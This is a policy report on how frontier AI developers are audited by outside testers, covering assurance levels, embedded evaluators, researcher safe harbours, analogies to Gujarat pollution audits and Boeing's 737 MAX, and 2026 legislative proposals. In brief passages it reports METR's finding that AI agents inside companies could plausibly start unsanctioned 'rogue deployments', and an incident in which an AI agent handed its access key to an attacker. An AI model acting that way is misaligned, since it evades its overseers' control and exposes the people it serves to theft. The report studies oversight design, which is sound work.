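The most important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because auditors at the lower two levels can find mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch a company that tries to deceive them. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements as true, while an AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that the areas sampled are typical.

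Suppose a developer runs 40 internal systems and one has no safeguards. An auditor who picks eight at random has a 20% chance of including it. If the developer leaves that system off the list, the chance is zero, however many the auditor picks. The FDA could demand data on every patient and inspect hospitals, yet ChemoCentryx got past its review by withholding one date. No tester of frontier models has comparable legal powers, so a favourable report at AAL-1 or AAL-2 should reassure only readers who already think the company is basically honest.

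By December 2026, progress was somewhat behind this timetable. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR went beyond AAL-1 by examining how the companies used AI themselves, but the assessment window was only four weeks. For its autumn study of research speed at Anthropic, METR had much of the access expected at AAL-2, including staff interviews and extensive internal data, but the study covered only one question at one company. No one appears to have claimed any of the four levels for a published assessment.

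AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027. It requires auditors who can examine any decision at the company and an oversight body that reads their unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself, but no such body appears to exist.

### Working inside the company

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in the paper's conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument is hard to fault.

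*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people got company equipment and workspace, and they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions, but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

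In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes a narrower arrangement, in which four organisations each examine an agreed subject.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | From October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
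| Subject | Risk across the company | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Internal tools, much like an employee | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
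| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Remarks by staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

METR also has an agreement with OpenAI. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed to another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It is probably the least useful of the four for a regulator.

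Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious restriction because the Hugging Face hack involved experimental internal models. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will also publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a regulator can ask OpenAI about each refusal.

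Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain its own limits as essential. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. This rule could matter a lot, because few employees would report a serious problem on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

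OpenAI is right that standards are lacking. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the same of standards for what embedded evaluators should see and how they should report it. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI offered so much less than Altman had promised.

Anthropic gives deeper access, though readers may not see much of the result. For METR's November study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it used that right heavily. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state whether they depended on redacted material, and list important evidence it could not discuss. A regulator with the necessary legal power could use such a list to demand the missing evidence.

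OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems first. A delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but the 90-day delay common for software flaws would have been longer than the ten weeks between Mythos 5.1 and its successor.

### Government institutes

The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), mostly depend on developers' consent for access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in 2024 to give it access to major models before and after release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that its outside assessors, including both institutes, had received early versions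 of o3 as well as the final candidates.

This access can be deep. The British institute tested the Astra models with their safeguards off and published the results itself. But a developer can end the access whenever it wants. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026. The institute had tested Mythos 5 in July, which led to an embarrassing incident for Anthropic. Whatever the company's reasons, an arrangement that lets a developer stop after a bad result gives weak protection against selective reporting. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can order access.

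Governments have classified information that private testers can't easily get. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, notes that outside assessment can be particularly helpful on classified subjects, where a developer may lack the necessary data. For example, a government specialist in nuclear weapons can tell whether a model's answer is dangerously accurate, but the developer's staff may not be allowed to see the information needed to judge it.

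### What access costs the developer

An outside tester who learns how a developer trains its models could pass that information to a rival or have it stolen. METR tries to prevent this by giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's answers. Its new staff practise deflecting awkward questions, and outside experts help test its security (METR, 2026).

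Those measures did not prevent two incidents in 2026, which METR (2026) described in August. In March a researcher put an AI-written application on a personal cloud server, and a flaw silently disabled the application's login check. An attacker asked an AI agent on the server for its access key and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 of computing credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing, and the key had no spending limit.

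In May, while attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a tool that would have let an outsider read unpublished test data. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but it included some data from restricted models. METR took the tool offline, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher eventually reported it. METR believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

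The separation worked in March, when the theft reached only public models because the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. In May the separation failed, and METR was partly lucky. It has since hired a head of security and moved its public applications away from its internal systems. These incidents are a good reason to be careful about what leaves a developer's premises, but they don't justify refusing access, since Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have also had research secrets stolen.

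Testers can avoid much of the risk by working on the developer's machines, as METR does at Anthropic and Transluce will at OpenAI, but the company may then be able to see what they search for. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI model could summarise material too sensitive to share. That would protect the secrets, but someone would have to check that the summary left nothing important out, especially if the developer's own model wrote it.

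A model without safeguards is dangerous if misused, and so are detailed results from tests of whether a model can help build weapons. The usual answer is to vet the testers, keep the model on the developer's servers and publish only a summary. Because readers of the summary can't check the details, a full report to a regulator becomes more important.

Supporting outside testers takes engineering time. The Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating a test properly requires a nearly identical model and complete documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that these are often hard to provide. Staff also have to answer questions, as they did for METR's reviews of Anthropic. Standard tools and record-keeping would reduce the work. A careful developer should do some of it anyway, because a company needs to be able to reconstruct its own tests.

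To reduce delays to a model's release, testers can begin on early versions while training continues, as OpenAI has allowed some to do since GPT-4. This shortens the last round of testing but can't replace it, because an early version may lack abilities that the final one has. The Forum would have developers decide when and how deeply to involve outside testers. Developers know their own schedules best, but if they control the timing, they may give a tester only ten days with a model whose release date is already fixed.

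### Researchers without a contract

Researchers can also test public models without asking anyone, but the developers' rules often forbid it. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits deliberately bypassing a model's guardrails without permission, and OpenAI's terms contain a similar ban. An academic who checks whether a chatbot can be talked into giving weapons advice may therefore lose their account, and could in principle be sued. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear how far it covers research into harmful answers.

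In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for outside researchers, and hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting them. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close their accounts, and to allow an independent review if it does. In a second paper in 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body to pass the reports on, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

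Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours for auditors and other researchers who follow established good practice. Without this condition, someone planning an attack could claim to be doing research. But if each developer decides what good practice means, it could use the condition to exclude its critics.

Adoption has been patchy. OpenAI extended its protection to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid selected researchers to try to break their biological safeguards, and OpenAI required a nondisclosure agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published standard safe-harbour terms for AI research that companies can adopt. The frontier AI laws in California and New York contain no safe harbour for outside researchers. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined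 to recommend a copyright exemption for AI safety testing, partly because it thought the obstacles to testing came from companies' control over their platforms.

The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest. Developers that sign it agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the Code's exception for similarly safe models applies. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators avoid causing harm and follow the developer's disclosure policy. That policy can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The developer still chooses among applicants, using criteria it publishes, and researchers it turns down get neither the access nor the protection.

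## Who should choose and pay the outside tester?

Outside testers of AI models mostly work at the developer's invitation, and a tester who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on what happens when a company loses control over who checks it comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and send the readings to the regulator. The formal safeguards were that the regulator certified the auditors and could strike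 off any who filed false reports, and that no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row.

But plants could shop around for an auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

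The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 kept the old system, while 233 chosen at random came under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 233 plants an auditor, whom it had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

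Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| The colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

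Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Even if every plant that met the limit got a favourable report, such a report from a certified third party raised the chance that a plant met the limit only from 41% to 44%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more violations at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had, so the new rules did not simply attract more honest auditors.

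Plants under the new rules also polluted less: about six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. That estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11. Most of the drop was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator seldom ordered a closure or cut off a plant's electricity for a small violation, but often did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to cut pollution.

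### Which part worked, and would it work for AI?

The experiment cannot show which of the new rules made the difference, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. The sample was too small to test each rule separately. Accuracy pay may have helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but that comparison relies on assumptions about what would have happened without it.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, it will look for a lenient one even when the fee comes from a central pool. Without repeat checks, an assigned auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. This argument is persuasive, and it means a government that copies only the central pool cannot expect Gujarat's results.

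AI developers and their testers face the same conflict of interest, but the reform would probably work less well for them. A college can check a smoke reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later, but there is no agreed true value for how dangerous a model is. If a regulator paid AI testers for matching a second tester's result, it might reward them for sharing the second tester's mistakes. It could more safely pay for accuracy on narrow facts, such as whether a filter ran on all of a company's traffic.

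There would also be far fewer AI assessments to check. If each reading has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the colleges have an 89% chance of checking at least one of an auditor's ten invented readings. At the same rate, a tester who assesses two AI developers a year would have only a 36% chance of being checked that year, so a regulator would need to repeat a much larger share of the work.

Reassigning testers at random every year would also waste effort where they need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, which would suit testers embedded in an AI company. A fixed term of two or three years would give them time to learn the systems, and they would not have to please the developer to keep the job.

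Finally, Gujarat's regulator had real power over the plants. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of them had their utilities disconnected at least once. Better reports on AI models will achieve less if nobody has to act on them.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

A regulator can also have a company's own employees do the checking for the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve new aircraft designs in the United States, has done this for more than 50 years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, describes the extent of the practice at Boeing.

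Under a programme that began in 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of employees who act for the FAA and decide whether parts of an aircraft meet the agency's rules. Before then, the FAA appointed these engineers individually, and each dealt with a contact at the agency. Under the new programme, Boeing appointed them, and they communicated with the FAA's experts through Boeing managers. This spared the experts many routine questions but made it harder for a worried engineer to reach them.

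The FAA meant to delegate the well-understood, low-risk work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 staff, including about 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior.

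One of the new features was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated that too. The committee concluded that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed all 346 people on board.

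In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure". The committee also found several cases in which these employees knew of a safety problem and did not tell the FAA because no rule required them to, though some had raised it inside Boeing. Often they failed because they saw their job too narrowly, which is easy to do when the company pays your salary and your manager decides what reaches the regulator.

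The FAA's own staff were also subject to outside pressure. On at least two issues, senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents from the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One respondent compared meetings with Boeing to turning up at "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the safety staff responded to the survey, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

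Flying can be very safe even when the regulator delegates certification work to manufacturers. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death, and in 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. But that record mostly reflects designs that engineers already understood well. The 737 MAX shows how delegation can fail when a feature is new. The regulator needs its best people to review new and risky features, and when it has too few of them, it is tempted to delegate those features too. Frontier AI raises the same problem for almost the whole system, because nearly everything about a frontier model is new.

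### The 2020 reform

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the employees whom a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf, and a manufacturer that interferes with their work can face a penalty. The law also limits what the FAA may delegate on critical features. It strengthens staffing in the division that oversees Boeing, according to airfreight.news' *Watchdog Calls FAA Oversight Still Inadequate After Reforms*.

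The results so far are mixed. Congress ordered an independent review of delegation, and AirInsight's *FAA Administrator’s report on Boeing* describes a review panel that read 4,000 pages of company documents and held more than 250 interviews. In February 2024 the review panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the scope for retaliation, but that managers could still influence the pay of people who acted for the FAA. In January 2024, a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight. The fault lay in how Boeing had built the aircraft rather than in the design the FAA had approved, so the accident is weak evidence about the reform of design approvals.

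*FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024), an audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, found that the FAA did not use data to decide which parts of Boeing's production to examine and had no criteria for returning powers it had taken from the company. AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* reports that the agency has since renewed Boeing's delegation for three years.

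In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue the final certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and the agency's own inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA could cheaply test whether Boeing's employees are more lenient by comparing the faults each group found, similar to the comparison in Gujarat.

### A tester that takes no fee

METR relies mainly on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a lot of free access to the companies' models, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. Its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 is a good test of how independent a tester can be when developers don't pay it but can still deny it access.

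Each company gave METR its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could publish. METR used the approved material to write one public report on all four companies. It sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits after hearing their comments. No company could veto the public report, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.

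The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information.

Letting companies leave unannounced creates the same problem as an unreported trial. Suppose that one company in five would get a bad report, and that half of those companies would leave. Only 11% of the remaining companies would have a bad report, and readers could not correct for the missing ones because they would not know that any had left. METR could fix this by naming the participants at the start, though some companies might then refuse to take part.

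METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice, but METR may have been quicker to drop one that would annoy a company than one that would please it.

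METR's public report still reached the unwelcome conclusion that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", though not highly robust ones. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR stood by its findings and was unusually open about the compromises behind them. It also wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it had already said it did not mean to present itself as an auditor or as a source of meaningful oversight.

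Ending the developer's payments to the tester helps, but the tester still isn't independent while the developer controls access. Even if a company can't cut METR's fee, it can decline the next pilot. Fixing that would take a law that gives the tester a right to access.

### Ways to choose and pay

Choosing the tester and paying the tester are separate decisions, though people often treat them as one. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that a regulator should deal with both.

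| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer | The developer | Lenient testers get more work |
| Donors pay | The tester and developer, by agreement | Donors | The developer can refuse access |
| Insurer pays | The insurer | Developers, through premiums | The insurer ignores losses it doesn't cover |
| Industry levy | Whoever runs the fund | All developers | The industry may gain control of the fund |
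| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | Usually the developer, at a fixed rate | It needs several qualified testers |
| Government examiners | The regulator | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Low pay, few staff and political pressure |
| Accredited private auditors | Usually the developer, from an official list | The developer | The developer can pick the most lenient on the list |

An insurer has a better motive than most, because it loses money if its tester misses a danger. For this reason, American insurers in the nineteenth century began inspecting the steam boilers they covered. But an insurer doesn't bear losses above the policy's limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion for a disaster that would cost $100 billion, and a test would lower the chance of it by a tenth of a percentage point. The test is worth $100 million to society but only $1 million to the insurer.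 Insurers could pay for useful tests of ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong information, but they would pay for far too few tests of the worst failures.

A levy solves only the problem of who pays. If every developer pays into a fund but still picks its own tester, the testers will compete to be picked.

Accreditation by a public body is the arrangement American companies know best, because it governs the audits of their accounts. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created an oversight board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Congress let companies keep hiring their own auditors and did not require them to change firms regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator had testified in favour of such a requirement. European carmakers likewise choose their test laboratory from an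 official list. Accreditation keeps out incompetent testers but does little to stop competent ones from trying to please the companies that hire them.

Gujarat's old audit system is the clearest warning that the threat of losing certification may not keep testers honest. Its auditors could lose their certificates for lying, but they still falsely reported nearly three in ten readings.

### Proposals in 2026

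In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would require large frontier developers to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that checks whether they comply with the law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of CAISI, the federal institute that tests AI models, would license and oversee these bodies.

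The verifiers would check each developer twice a year, assess whether its safety framework was adequate, and send the results to CAISI. Roll Call (2026) reports that a developer that avoided the audit or made material misrepresentations could owe up to $1 million a day. That is much more than California can impose for a false statement. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* adds that the draft would shield the verifiers from liability and builds on SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed and which also requires independent audits.

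If "retain" means that the developer picks its verifier and pays it directly, the draft would recreate much of Gujarat's old system, with licensed auditors who depend on the companies they audit. The liability shield would then remove one of the few remaining penalties for careless work. CAISI could fix much of this by repeating a random share of the checks itself.

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a more careful plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The draft act would have the same private body judge both whether a developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Under ARI's plan, private verifiers could eventually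 help with the first question, but the government would always decide the second.

ARI thinks that no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet, so it would start with government examiners alone.

| Phase | First examiner | Second examiner |
|---|---|---|
| One | Government | None |
| Two | Government | A private verifier that the developer chooses |
| Three | A private verifier that the developer chooses | A private verifier that the government assigns |

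A subject such as cyberattacks would move to the next phase only when an official certified that it had enough accredited verifiers. The government would keep doing some examinations in every subject, partly so that its staff stayed competent enough to check the verifiers' work. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator. ARI would rotate the examiners, restrict their moves to and from jobs at developers, and limit the share of its income a verifier could earn from any one developer.

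In the plan's third phase, two verifiers would examine the same subject, one chosen by the developer and one not. The developer's chosen verifier would know about the other. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review, and a verifier could lose its accreditation. This would resemble Gujarat's repeat checks but cover every examination instead of a fifth of them. It would still miss errors that both verifiers made.

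Developers have made their own proposals. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. New testers could therefore start work more easily, which matters when there are so few, but a developer could also hire almost anyone. OpenAI proposed making CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models while overriding state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). None of these plans governs the auditors that six companies promised the White House they would hire by the end of December.

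### Capture, cost and scarce experts

Under any such scheme, the examiners may come to serve the companies they examine. The FAA shows that this can happen even to a public body with legal powers and a long tradition of safety. ARI tries to reduce the risk by limiting the share of a verifier's income that can come from one developer, but the limit has to work in a very small market. If the limit were a quarter, each verifier would need at least four clients, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Nearly every verifier would then work for nearly every developer, so it could survive losing any one client but would still depend on the industry as a whole.

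Two examiners who report separately are probably a better defence, because a developer would have to win over both. Publishing their disagreements would also help, since a regulator that had grown too friendly with the developer could otherwise quietly settle them in the developer's favour.

Cost is a weaker objection. In Gujarat the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. No one can make a similar calculation for AI with any confidence. But even an audit that cost $5 million a year, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect for their higher levels of assurance, would be 5% of the training budget of the smallest developer that ARI's plan covers, and a far smaller share for the largest. Developers have more reason to worry about delay, which a regulator could limit by examining the company throughout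 the year instead of starting when a model is ready for release.

The shortage of experts is the most serious practical problem. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes writes that METR, which she leads, competes directly with AI companies for staff, and that the pay those companies offer limits its hiring. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory to help the government compete for the same people. It believes the government can build enough expertise but may not have enough people to examine every developer continuously, so it would bring in private verifiers later.

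Several of the safeguards would make the shortage worse. Licensing keeps out bad testers, but also some good ones who cannot afford the paperwork. Restricting moves between testers and developers protects independence, but it would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they work for a developer now or did recently. Barring people from examining a former employer for a year or two would exclude fewer of them than barring them from examining any developer.

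Liability involves a similar trade-off. New verifiers may not enter the market if one mistake could bankrupt them, so ARI would accept some protection from liability while government examiners do the same work alongside them. It would reduce that protection once the public depended on the private verifiers' findings. That seems right, because a verifier that cannot be sued has less to lose from a careless report, and by then nobody else would be checking its work.

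Random assignment also does little when there are few testers. If only two organisations can test a model for biological risks, a developer has an even chance of getting the one it prefers. In such cases, a regulator would do better to use both or have its own staff repeat part of the work.
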